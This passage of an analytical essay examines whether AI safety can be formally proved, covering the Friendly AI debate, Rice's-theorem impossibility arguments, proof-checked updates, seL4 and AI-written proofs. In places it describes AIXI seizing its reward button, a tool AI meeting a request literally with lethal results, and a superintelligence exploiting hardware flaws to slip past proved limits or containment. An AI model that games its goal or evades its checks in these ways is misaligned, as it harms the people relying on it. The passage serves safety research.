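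On that definition, "provably" means only that someone knows the odds, and the position differs little from Legg's. Both sides would compare chances of survival, but they disagreed about whether anyone could know a design's odds without a deep theory of how it works.

Events have supported Legg's forecast about timing. The institute later gave up most of this research because AI was advancing faster than the theory. Getting ahead does not make other people's systems safe, and Legg had not said that it would.

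In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala used the race as an argument for partial safeguards. They compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving safeguards that work 40% of the time, which gives a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of a good outcome. If people can pursue both without taking effort from either, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%.

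If the safeguards work less than a quarter of the time, they are worth less than the 10% chance of complete safety. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that their inventors might give a 40% chance but that he knew had none. If he was right, partial safeguards would be useless but not necessarily harmful. They would do harm if they took people away from better work or made somebody confident enough to switch on a dangerous machine.

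Fox and Sotala agreed that if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, the institute should pursue a complete theory, however unlikely success was. But they did not think anyone knew that such a takeoff would follow.

Fox and Sotala's best argument, which does not depend on who finishes first, is that a theorem about an ideal design would not apply to a program that differs greatly from it. People at the institute had told them that its design would be quicker to build than others, because decisions about safety are also basic decisions about how an AGI should work. Fox and Sotala compared this hoped-for design with AIXI, an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. Researchers had built toy systems based on AIXI, but Fox and Sotala expected any working AGI to differ greatly from such a mathematical ideal. The program that people actually ran would then need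 the same safeguards as an unproved one. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving things about the running program, as they do for parts of chips, but the institute's own results were about idealised agents.

Yudkowsky said that Friendly AI had never been about "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He wanted to avoid a separate chance of error each time the AI rewrote itself. He also argued that high standards are useful even if they are not met, because someone content with a 40% chance of success will stop thinking before discovering why the design fails. He advised people to pick one part of the problem and ask how they could solve it and know that they had.

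This is good advice, and it has worked for ordinary programs. People trying to prove TimSort correct found a bug that years of use had not fully exposed. But it is a reason to attempt proofs, not to build nothing until one succeeds. Yudkowsky was fairly modest about whether a proof was necessary. He said he held himself to these requirements because he had not yet found a way around them.

### When the proof is wrong

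Wei Dai argued in a 2011 comment that proving an AGI Friendly looks harder than proving a cipher secure. Dai had published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login. He feared that people would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety.

Another reader asked why Friendliness should resemble cryptography, since proofs that algorithms are correct seem to fail much less often. Dai suggested two reasons. Programmers can test an algorithm and discard it if it is wrong, so they seldom try to prove something false. It is also easier to define correctness for an algorithm than security for a cipher. Dai thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security.

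Testing claims before trying to prove them can make accepted proofs much more reliable. Suppose reviewers accept every correct proof and 5% of the faulty proofs offered for false claims. If earlier tests have removed most of the false claims, so that 99 in 100 of those left are true, only about one accepted proof in 2,000 is for a false claim. If only one claim in 100 is true, about 83% of accepted proofs are for false claims. Having a machine check every step can reduce the 5% to almost nothing, but it does not help if the definition of safety is wrong.

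In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's post, a research assistant in cryptography gave an example of a test showing that a proof was wrong. A major peer-reviewed journal had published a theorem, and a student tried to implement it as part of a thesis. Somebody then found a counterexample.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky quoted Dai's comment and said it understated the risk. He saw two more ways a proof could be misleading. It might accurately express the programmers' values, but those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated. Or the goal might be fine but the AGI's picture of the world wrong, and this might become apparent only after the AGI had changed its surroundings.

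These possibilities help explain why Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even after a hundred experts had checked the argument. Suppose the result is good only if the definition captures what the programmers intended, their intentions are good, and the AGI understands the world correctly. If each condition independently has a 46% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is just under 10%. So Karnofsky could have reached his figure without thinking any one mistake was very likely. But he offered no evidence for such odds and admitted he had no tight argument for his figure.

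He relied more on the general rule that complex plans usually fail without feedback. Launching a proved AGI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without any experiment. The institute's own reasoning supports his objection, because if a small mistake in the goals is fatal, a small mistake in the specification is fatal too, and a proof does not correct it.

Karnofsky proposed instead an AGI that works as a tool, like the route planner in Google Maps. It would calculate which action would best achieve an aim and display the plan instead of carrying it out. People could use it to test a proposed goal safely before giving that goal to a machine that acts.

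Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) dealt only with the tool proposal. He agreed that building an AI that never modified itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, but said this was only one part of the work, because the builders would still have to specify what counts as a good explanation to the user. In an example he adapted from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will soon die and nothing can be done, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

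The reply also describes how mathematics can show that a design is unsafe long before anyone can prove one safe. When a designer explains an AGI in ordinary language and someone points out a danger, the designer can always say that they meant something else. An exact design leaves less room for that. Yudkowsky said that Marcus Hutter had specified AIXI so clearly that, after some discussion with people from the institute, Hutter recognised that it would kill its users and seize its reward button.

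### What the institute said it meant by proof

In his 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser accepted both of Dai's worries. He expected Friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it requires a lot of philosophy, which humans are "notoriously bad" at.

His main example was the gap that Ron Rivest found in Michael Rabin's encryption system. In that system, the user publishes a number n that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. Decrypting means finding a number whose square leaves that remainder, and there are usually four. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably find such a number can also factor n.

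The proof also shows how to attack the system. Rabin had proved that anyone who can decrypt messages can factor n, so an adversary who persuades the user to decrypt messages and reveal the answers can factor n too. For example, if n is 77, which is 7 × 11, the adversary can square 10 and divide by 77 to get a remainder of 23. The squares of 32, 45 and 67 also leave 23, so a user who decrypts 23 may answer with any of the four numbers. If the answer is 45, the adversary subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 would reveal the other prime, while 10 or 67 would reveal nothing and the adversary would try again.

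Muehlhauser mentioned other gaps. Rabin's theorem guarantees security only if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Attackers have also broken systems by measuring the electricity a computer uses or the radiation it gives off, which most proofs don't cover. An AGI's makers would have to foresee such gaps, and the AGI might be better at finding them than they are.

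Muehlhauser claimed only that a proof gives people more confidence, other things being equal, and that it complements testing. He wrote at first that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A year later he added several passages that a reader had sent in, including one from October 2008 in which Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. Such passages gave the critics some reason to misread Yudkowsky, if they did misread him.

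The institute's leaders were more specific in an October 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy published a transcript. Amodei asked about a vision system that learns from data in a way nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one in a Friendly AI, as long as the learning method was well understood and the system did not decide what to do. He wanted more rigour in the parts that choose actions, and especially in those that change the AI itself, where a mistake could permanently alter its purpose.

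He also said he would accept a 99.999% chance of success, but he did not believe that statistical testing could establish even 90%. Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case something fails. Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover benefits from going somewhere simple, because in space "there's not that much stuff". Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would take far more work.

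These answers defend the institute against the charge of promising certainty, but they weaken its original demand. If a proof only adds confidence, people have to compare it with other ways of gaining confidence, such as better tests, gradual release or limits on what the AI can do. Muehlhauser made no such comparison. Nothing in his post supports the second half of its slogan, that an AI without a proof "definitely won't work". That claim still depended on Yudkowsky's argument that errors accumulate over many rewrites.

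The narrower demand, for a proof about only the part of an AI that rewrites its code, is easier to defend. It is more realistic than demanding a proof about every part, and it avoids several of Goertzel's objections. But the Löbian obstacle arises in proofs about self-rewriting, so the institute's narrower demand still included the part of the problem that is hardest for logic.

### Goertzel's later work on stable goals

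Fourteen years after his essay, Goertzel took up much the same question as the institute. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he asked how an AI could keep rewriting itself while its main goals stayed the same or changed only slowly. He rejected making part of the AI unchangeable, because he expected an AI of at least human ability to work around the fixed part or persuade somebody to change it. Instead, he proposed giving the AI a "metagoal", a goal about how its goals may change.

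In the simplest version, the AI compares the latest change in its goals with the one before and tries to ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

G(t) stands for the AI's goals at time t, N is a fixed interval, d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. Suppose c is 0.9 and the first change has size 1. The next is smaller than 0.9, the one after that smaller than 0.81, and so on. The total is less than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however many changes follow. If we could rely on an AI to obey this rule, and a total change of 10 was harmless, a billion modifications would be no more dangerous than a hundred.

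Goertzel does not expect the AI to obey the rule perfectly. He thinks random events will keep disturbing its goals, so the changes will shrink to a small, steady size rather than to zero. The total change then no longer has a limit, because the rule compares each change only with the previous one and so does not pull the goals back to where they started. If every change is about 0.001 in size and random in direction, a billion of them will typically move the goals a distance of about 30.

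Goertzel uses a theorem about contractions to argue that the AI will nevertheless settle down. A contraction is an operation that always brings two different starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same end point from any starting point. He applies this to the probabilities of the AI's possible states, including its goals, and argues that the metagoal makes the AI's development a contraction on average.

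But an AI can obey the metagoal without its development being a contraction. Suppose that goals are numbers. One AI's goals move from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, and approach 2. Another's move from 100 to 101, then to 101.5 and 101.75, and approach 102. Both AIs obey the metagoal with c set to 0.6, but their goals stay 100 apart. If the development of such AIs were a contraction, they would all end up with the same pattern of goals, whatever goals their makers had given them, so the result would be stable but would not preserve the original goals.

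Goertzel calls the work "semi-formal" and says that he only sketches the proofs. He lists seven ways in which the argument could fail. For instance, the AI might put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare event might change its goals drastically, or the measure d might not capture the differences that matter. In more ambitious versions, the AI may also revise the metagoal and d itself, so much depends on how well it judges which changes are small. Goertzel says he is looking for ways to make good behaviour more likely, not for absolute guarantees.

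He has therefore moved somewhat closer to the institute's approach since 2010. His essay mainly recommended experiments, whereas he now states a condition that should survive self-modification and looks for theorems about it. But he still wants to develop the theory by trying it out on early systems, and no one could certify an AI with the result.

The paper comes closest to formal proof where it discusses goals that may change at a limited pace. Goertzel suggests that an AI with a formal model of itself might prove an upper bound on how much its goals could change in a given period. Such a proof would be useful, but it would bound only the speed of the change. If an AI's goals could change by 1% in each period, they could be entirely different after a hundred periods.

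## Theorems said to rule out certified safety

Goertzel and Legg doubted that anyone would find a proof of Friendliness in time. Other critics argue that such a proof is mathematically impossible. They usually start from a theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with each input, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For the AI that runs the dam, "never closes all the gates at once" is a non-trivial behavioural property. "Is shorter than 100 lines" is not behavioural, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

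### From the halting problem to harm

Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this to harm. Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program will harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

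1. Run T on I, without letting it affect anything outside the computer.
2. Do something harmful, such as closing all the gates of the dam.

The new program reaches step 2 only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops on I. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether T stops. Since no algorithm can determine this for every T and I, the checker cannot exist. The proof for other behavioural properties has the same form. If a program that does nothing has the property, step 2 runs a program that lacks it. Otherwise, step 2 runs a program that has it.

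The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Suppose T searches for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds any. The two-step program is then harmless, because no such numbers exist. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this, so even a short program can be extremely hard to certify.

Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among very simple programs of a given size. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size, but people have identified it for some small sizes. In 2016, it was still unknown whether about 40 of the "five-state" programs ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state program with a proof that the proof assistant Coq checked.

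Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. They also reject the usual solution of verifying only restricted kinds of program, because they think a superintelligence has to be too general for that. But an AI can be able to run any program and still be limited in how it acts on the results. The dam's AI could run any program, while a separate short routine, the only code connected to the gates, always left one gate open. An engineer could prove that this AI never closes all the gates.

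*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. However, people can write predictable programs in an expressive language as well as unpredictable ones.

### Who checks the checker

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people cannot fully verify or control advanced AI. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) relies mainly on a regress. A program that checks proofs may contain a mistake, so something else has to check that program, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking makes a mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. Yampolskiy concluded that AI is "unverifiable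 and so potentially unsafe".

By this standard, nobody has verified anything, even basic arithmetic. Yampolskiy applied the standard to his own paper, saying that its argument was not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". He also thought that repeated checking could provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". MIRI had already conceded that no proof gives complete certainty, and Yampolskiy quotes Muehlhauser saying so. The regress is a good reason to keep the trusted checker small, but it doesn't show that the remaining doubt has to be large.

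He also proposed that capability and control trade off against each other, so that a more intelligent system is less predictable and harder to verify. In support, he quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of an operating system kernel, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour "because you just don't know what it will do". This is too strong, because Deep Blue's programmers could have proved that it would never make an illegal move, even though its moves could surprise them.

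### AI that always stops

Some researchers accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should avoid arbitrary programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a few components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Designers could build infinitely many different AIs this way, all with the property.

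Melo and colleagues also want every AI to stop after a limited number of steps. An agent that runs a model over and over may never stop, so they would add a counter that eventually forces it to. A "judge" program can then inspect each output before it takes effect and replace a bad one with a harmless default. In the dam, the judge could replace any command that closes all the gates. The whole system would then be safe by the judge's standard, even if nobody understood how the AI chose its commands.

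Melo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that if an AI always stops, its other properties become decidable. A program could take a number n, run another program, T, for n steps, and close all the gates if T has stopped by then. This program always stops, but finding out whether any n makes it close the gates requires finding out whether T ever stops. Checking every case also requires a limit on the length of the input, which Melo and colleagues do assume when they discuss neural networks. An input of L bits gives 2^L cases, or about 10^301 for 1,000 bits. They acknowledge that a decidable property may still be impractical to check, and that an AI that always stops may still have bad goals.

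Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the impossibility argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He first argues that for an AI that does not change, no verifier can be sound (approve only safe systems), complete (approve every safe system) and tractable (finish in a reasonable time) at once. If the AI can receive unlimited inputs, the obstacles are Rice's theorem and Gödel's.

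Gumbau Mezquita sees two other obstacles if the AI is finite and always stops. Checking even one finite machine can take far too long, which he compares to chess, a finite game with about 10^44 positions. And an AI that modifies itself may become a different finite machine, so he thinks a useful guarantee would have to cover every such machine. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have moved the problem without solving it.

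He is right that checking every case is hopeless for a large machine, but the argument about self-modification fails for a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Its program is stored in that memory, so a rewrite is just another change of state, and checking every state the computer can reach would cover every rewrite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem could matter if the AI kept adding hardware, but it rules out only a general method for deciding all statements about systems of every finite size. Particular statements of this kind can still be proved. For example, the proof that a sorting routine works covers lists of every finite length.

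A designer can give up completeness, one of the three requirements. The institute asked only for soundness, so this part of the paper does not affect its standard.

Limiting how long a check may run has another drawback. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that with such limits, an automatic check can accept exactly those updates that raise a score. But if the score counts only tasks that a program finishes in time, it can rise while the program gets worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, but it can solve only five of the original ten tasks.

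### Safety after the next rewrite

The part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper most relevant to Friendly AI is a theorem about self-modification, which he describes with a rule that rewrites any program into a successor. The theorem says that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule preserves its safety status, leaving a safe program safe or an unsafe one unsafe. This holds if the rule depends only on what a program does and preserves the status of some programs but not others. Preserving the status is then a non-trivial behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies. The paper assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, which would be odd if "safe" meant "never does harm", but the theorem doesn't need this assumption.

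He draws two stronger conclusions. Even if people know that a program is safe now, he argues, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be safe. He also argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. He calls this the "Safety–Generality Dichotomy" because he thinks such a system is no longer general.

Neither conclusion follows, as a small example shows. Suppose programs print numbers, and a program is unsafe if it prints 7 or never prints. The rewriting rule produces a successor that runs the old program, adds 2 to its output and prints the result. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. If a program never prints, neither does its successor, so both are unsafe. A program that prints 5 is safe, but its successor prints 7 and is unsafe. No algorithm can tell for every program whether its status will change, because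 some programs run forever without printing.

Suppose a program is safe if it prints a number other than 7, and each program's successor prints a number 2 higher. If we know that a program is safe, we know that it will print a number, so we can run it and see what the number is. The successor will be safe unless that number is 5. If the first program prints 0, the later ones print 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The output never stops changing, but it is always even and so is never 7, and this short proof certifies every version in advance.

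Other rewriting rules defeat every checker, even for programs known to be safe. One such rule makes a harmless program harmful exactly when some calculation inside it eventually stops. Engineers don't have to use such a rule, and Gumbau Mezquita says that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict an AI to a small set of permitted changes, though he points out that this gives up some capacity for self-improvement. The trade-off between generality and certified safety therefore depends on his definition of "general", which includes an ability that people also lack, unrestricted self-modification.

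He also considers letting one AI supervise another. He argues that the supervisor must itself be an AGI to judge everything an AGI might do, so nobody can certify that it will keep supervising correctly. Adding more supervisors above it doesn't solve the problem, because the top one always remains uncertified. A weaker supervisor can be certified, but it sees only part of what the AGI does and may miss a violation.

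To show what a weak supervisor can miss, he constructs a series of programs in which version t handles inputs 0 to t correctly and every larger input wrongly. Testers try only inputs 0 to t on version t, so every version passes all its tests even though it is unsafe. This proves that test results alone can't certify a changing program. But the supervisors in this part of the paper see only the outputs for a finite set of inputs. Someone who read the code would quickly find the instruction to misbehave on inputs above t.

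A supervisor can also be much simpler than the AI if the AI has to supply proofs, since checking a proof takes far less ingenuity than finding one. The supervisor also doesn't have to modify itself, though the argument about towers of supervisors assumes that it does. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own tools and methods for proving theorems. They cannot rewrite the Lean checker, which alone determines whether they have solved a problem. People still have to trust the checker.

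### Updates that carry a proof

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in his 2006 draft, ten years before the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. He cited Rice and gave the example of multiplier chips, whose designs engineers choose because they understand them. Rice's theorem rules out any single checker that is right about all programs, but an engineer needs only one program and a proof that it is safe, and can discard any design that is too hard to prove safe.

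This also works for a program that changes. Suppose the dam has a fixed update checker and a replaceable controller. The checker installs a new controller only if it comes with a formal proof that the controller will never close all the gates at once, and no controller can alter the checker. If the first controller is safe and the checker is sound, every later controller is safe too, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the checker is fixed.

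The checker will also reject some safe controllers:

| Proposed controller | Is it safe? | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts its measurements faster but gives the same commands | Yes | Accepts it, with a proof that the commands are the same |
| Looks for a contradiction in the checker's axioms and closes all the gates if it finds one | Yes, if the axioms are consistent | Rejects it, because consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency |
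| Runs the checker on its own proposal and closes all the gates only if the checker accepts it | Yes, because the checker rejects it | Rejects it |
| A large neural network that would in fact always leave a gate open | Yes | Rejects it, because nobody can find a proof |
| The same network, with a short routine that blocks any command to close the last open gate | Yes | Accepts it, with a proof about the routine |

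Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof, which they have formalised in Lean, uses a program like the one that runs the checker on itself. The result also holds for checks that make random choices, if they must have at least a two-thirds chance of being right in every case. The theorem does not cover checks that consult people.

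One theorem shows that a check which demands proofs will miss infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the check accepts by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements, because recognizing one may require knowing that the present program will run forever. If the check missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted updates would give a complete list, which is impossible.

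An engineer can't judge how much is lost from knowing that the checker rejects infinitely many programs, because anyone can turn one rejected program into infinitely many by adding useless instructions. Nobody wants a controller that closes the gates if the checker approves it, either. The neural network matters more in practice. It has no proof because nobody can find one, but a small change to the design makes a proof easy. That proof covers only the gates, not whether the network runs the dam well.

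Some working software already combines free-ranging agents with proved limits. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which AI agents write their own tools. Lean's type checker must accept a tool before the agent can use it, and the tool's type specifies which permissions it needs. Eisenach and colleagues proved that an accepted tool directly uses only approved building blocks, and that no agent can grant itself more authority. They still have to trust the software that translates the tools into Lean's core language. The build process prevents agents from forging permissions, but no theorem guarantees that it always will. Testing could reveal a way around the permissions but could not show that there is none. The theorems do not cover whether an agent uses its permissions well.

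### Refused improvements and trained networks

Even with a provable design, some good updates will be rejected. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the idea to the actions of AI agents, accepts that a task may fail when an agent cannot supply a proof, though the safety guarantee still holds. For the dam, this might mean a somewhat less efficient controller, but a self-improving AI might have to give up most of its improvement. The coding agents of Zhang and colleagues got better through changes that nobody knew how to prove useful. No theorem determines how large this loss is, and a developer who refuses to accept it could get ahead of one who does.

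The reply also assumes that somebody designs the AI. In his later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepted that people who choose a design can in theory avoid the limits of Rice's theorem, but predicted that in practice they would not. He noted that a leading AI conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. He reasoned that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, leaving a 91% chance of what he called an arbitrary AI.

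Conference attendance is poor evidence of who will build an AGI. The calculation also assumes that developers who care about safety would choose a design they could prove things about. Anthropic has staff who work on safety, yet it trains large neural networks as its competitors do. So Yampolskiy was largely right that people would not design advanced AI to make such proofs possible, though not for the reason he gave.

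Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so questions about a single run are decidable. A trained network is therefore not an arbitrary program in the sense of Rice's theorem. Proofs about it are still difficult because its developers choose the training method and the overall structure, while training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The sorting routine had an invariant because a programmer wrote the routine around it. Developers have no such reason to expect a useful invariant in a trained network, and they may be unable to find one if it exists.

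*On Controllability of AI* quotes Stuart Russell as writing that if people had to control a superintelligent machine they did not understand, "we would be toast". He counted machines produced by simulated evolution among such machines. Training resembles evolution because it also selects for results, and people have to work out afterwards how the trained system achieves them.

Engineers can still use a routine that has been proved correct to block a trained network's unsafe actions, but only where they can say exactly what to forbid, as with the dam's gates. To certify Friendliness, they would have to prove something about the network's goals, and nobody can yet locate those goals in a large network.

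## Verified software and the Guaranteed Safe AI programme

Nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network, but engineers have proved a good deal about ordinary software. Their best-known success is seL4, an operating-system microkernel whose verification Gerwin Klein led. A kernel controls a computer's hardware and keeps its programs apart, so a bug in the kernel can expose all of them. A microkernel leaves as much as possible to separate programs.

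The seL4 microkernel has about 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Klein and his colleagues, who published the first complete proof in 2009, wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request and proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code can't crash or overflow a buffer. Testing had found 16 defects before they verified the code, and the proof exposed another 144.

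Later proofs covered two security properties: integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn information without permission). Each proof applies to particular types of processor, and extending it to others is slow. Proofcraft, the company where Klein is now chief scientist, finished the correctness proof for the 64-bit Arm design (AArch64) in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025, and the confidentiality proof only in August 2026 (Proofcraft 2026).

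### The fine print of a security proof

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe, and that the start-up code, some short stretches of assembly code and the kernel's handling of the processor's caches are correct. The proofs also require that devices such as network cards cannot write to memory without going through the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

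These assumptions can fail. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program read memory it had no permission to read. They had found it by experimenting on real chips. No proof about seL4's code could have ruled it out, because the proofs assume that the processor's memory protection works.

Toby Murray, who had led the confidentiality proof, and Paul van Oorschot examined the value of such proofs in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018). The fine print is a proof's assumptions and definitions, which few users read. The side effects are the changes engineers make to a program so that they can prove something about it, and the restrictions users must observe for the proof to apply. To prove confidentiality for seL4, for instance, Murray's team had to assume that devices do not interrupt the processor, so programs have to keep checking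 whether a device needs attention.

Murray and van Oorschot asked how much of the gain in security comes from the proof and how much from the side effects of producing it. Engineers who simplify a kernel to verify it may make it safer even if they never finish the proof. Verified software is therefore weaker evidence that proof is necessary, since developers might get some of the same reliability by simplifying their designs and testing them thoroughly.

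Verified software has also done well against attackers. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and had experts try to break in. Nora Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the components held up under sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. Such tests are useful because attackers can look for weaknesses in the assumptions behind the proofs as well as in the code.

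### Proofs written by AI

Twenty person-years is too much for most software. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to change this. Language models often make things up, and someone usually has to find the mistakes. He thought such mistakes hardly matter in proofs, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project made use of fuzz tests that programmers had already written for these libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library while a tool feeds it one input after another and watches for crashes. Claude instead proved a statement about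 all of the inputs at once:

for every input s smaller than 64 MB, the test program run on s exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second would test about 3 × 10^13 in a year.

The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But most laptops and phones use other types of processor, and a compiler might introduce an error into the versions made for those. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach.

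OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that along the way Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The finished proofs run to about 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, writing them would take 18,000 person-years. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, since machine-written proofs tend to be wordy and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than the full correctness of seL4.

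Claude also proved a stronger result about one program, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard. Google DeepMind went further in November with *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. These include that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and that the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. The proofs apply to the machine code of Signal's library as it stands, so the software wasn't changed in the way that concerned Murray and van Oorschot.

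These projects largely answer the objection that proofs about ordinary software take too much work, but they don't make it easier to decide what to prove. Lean checks the Signal proofs, so nobody needs to read their roughly 6.5 million lines. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, which is three times the length of seL4's C code.

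Fuzz tests gave Anthropic specifications with very little effort, because everybody agrees that a library should not crash. Few other specifications are so easy to get. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that specifying and modelling a system are now the main difficulty (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). They describe an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude restate a program in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs, but it did not show that the program was correct. Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), is also optimistic about verification, but does not feel confident in a system just because it has been "formally verified", since people mean many different things by the phrase.

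### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro predicted that AI would soon make formal verification practical on a large scale, and called it the only path to an AGI that people could control. They suggested training a neural network, working out what it had learned, rewriting that as an ordinary program and proving the program safe. They also wanted hardware that would run a program only if it came with the required proof. Their main argument was that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible.

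That is true, but a proof only shows that something is impossible if its assumptions hold. A superintelligence that found another hardware flaw like Meltdown could exploit it without refuting any theorem. Like the Singularity Institute before them, Tegmark and Omohundro concluded rather quickly from the weakness of other methods that only proof would be enough.

A year later David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general plan with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, and others can check this certificate. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

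For the AI that runs the dam, suppose that an alert begins whenever the water comes within a metre of the top and ends when the water is back at its normal level. A very simple world model might be:

- During an alert, if the gates are at least half open, then in any hour the water rises by 10 cm with a probability of at most 20%, whatever happened before. Otherwise it falls by 10 cm.

The safety specification requires the probability, when an alert begins, that the water reaches the top before the alert ends to be at most one in a million. The verifier has to establish that the AI always keeps the gates at least half open during an alert, and that this is enough to meet the specification.

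To show that it is enough, give each water level a score of (1/4)^k, where k is the number of 10 cm steps left below the top. At the top the score is 1. If the probability of a rise is exactly 20%, the expected score an hour later is

0.2 × (1/4)^(k−1) + 0.8 × (1/4)^(k+1) = (1/4)^k

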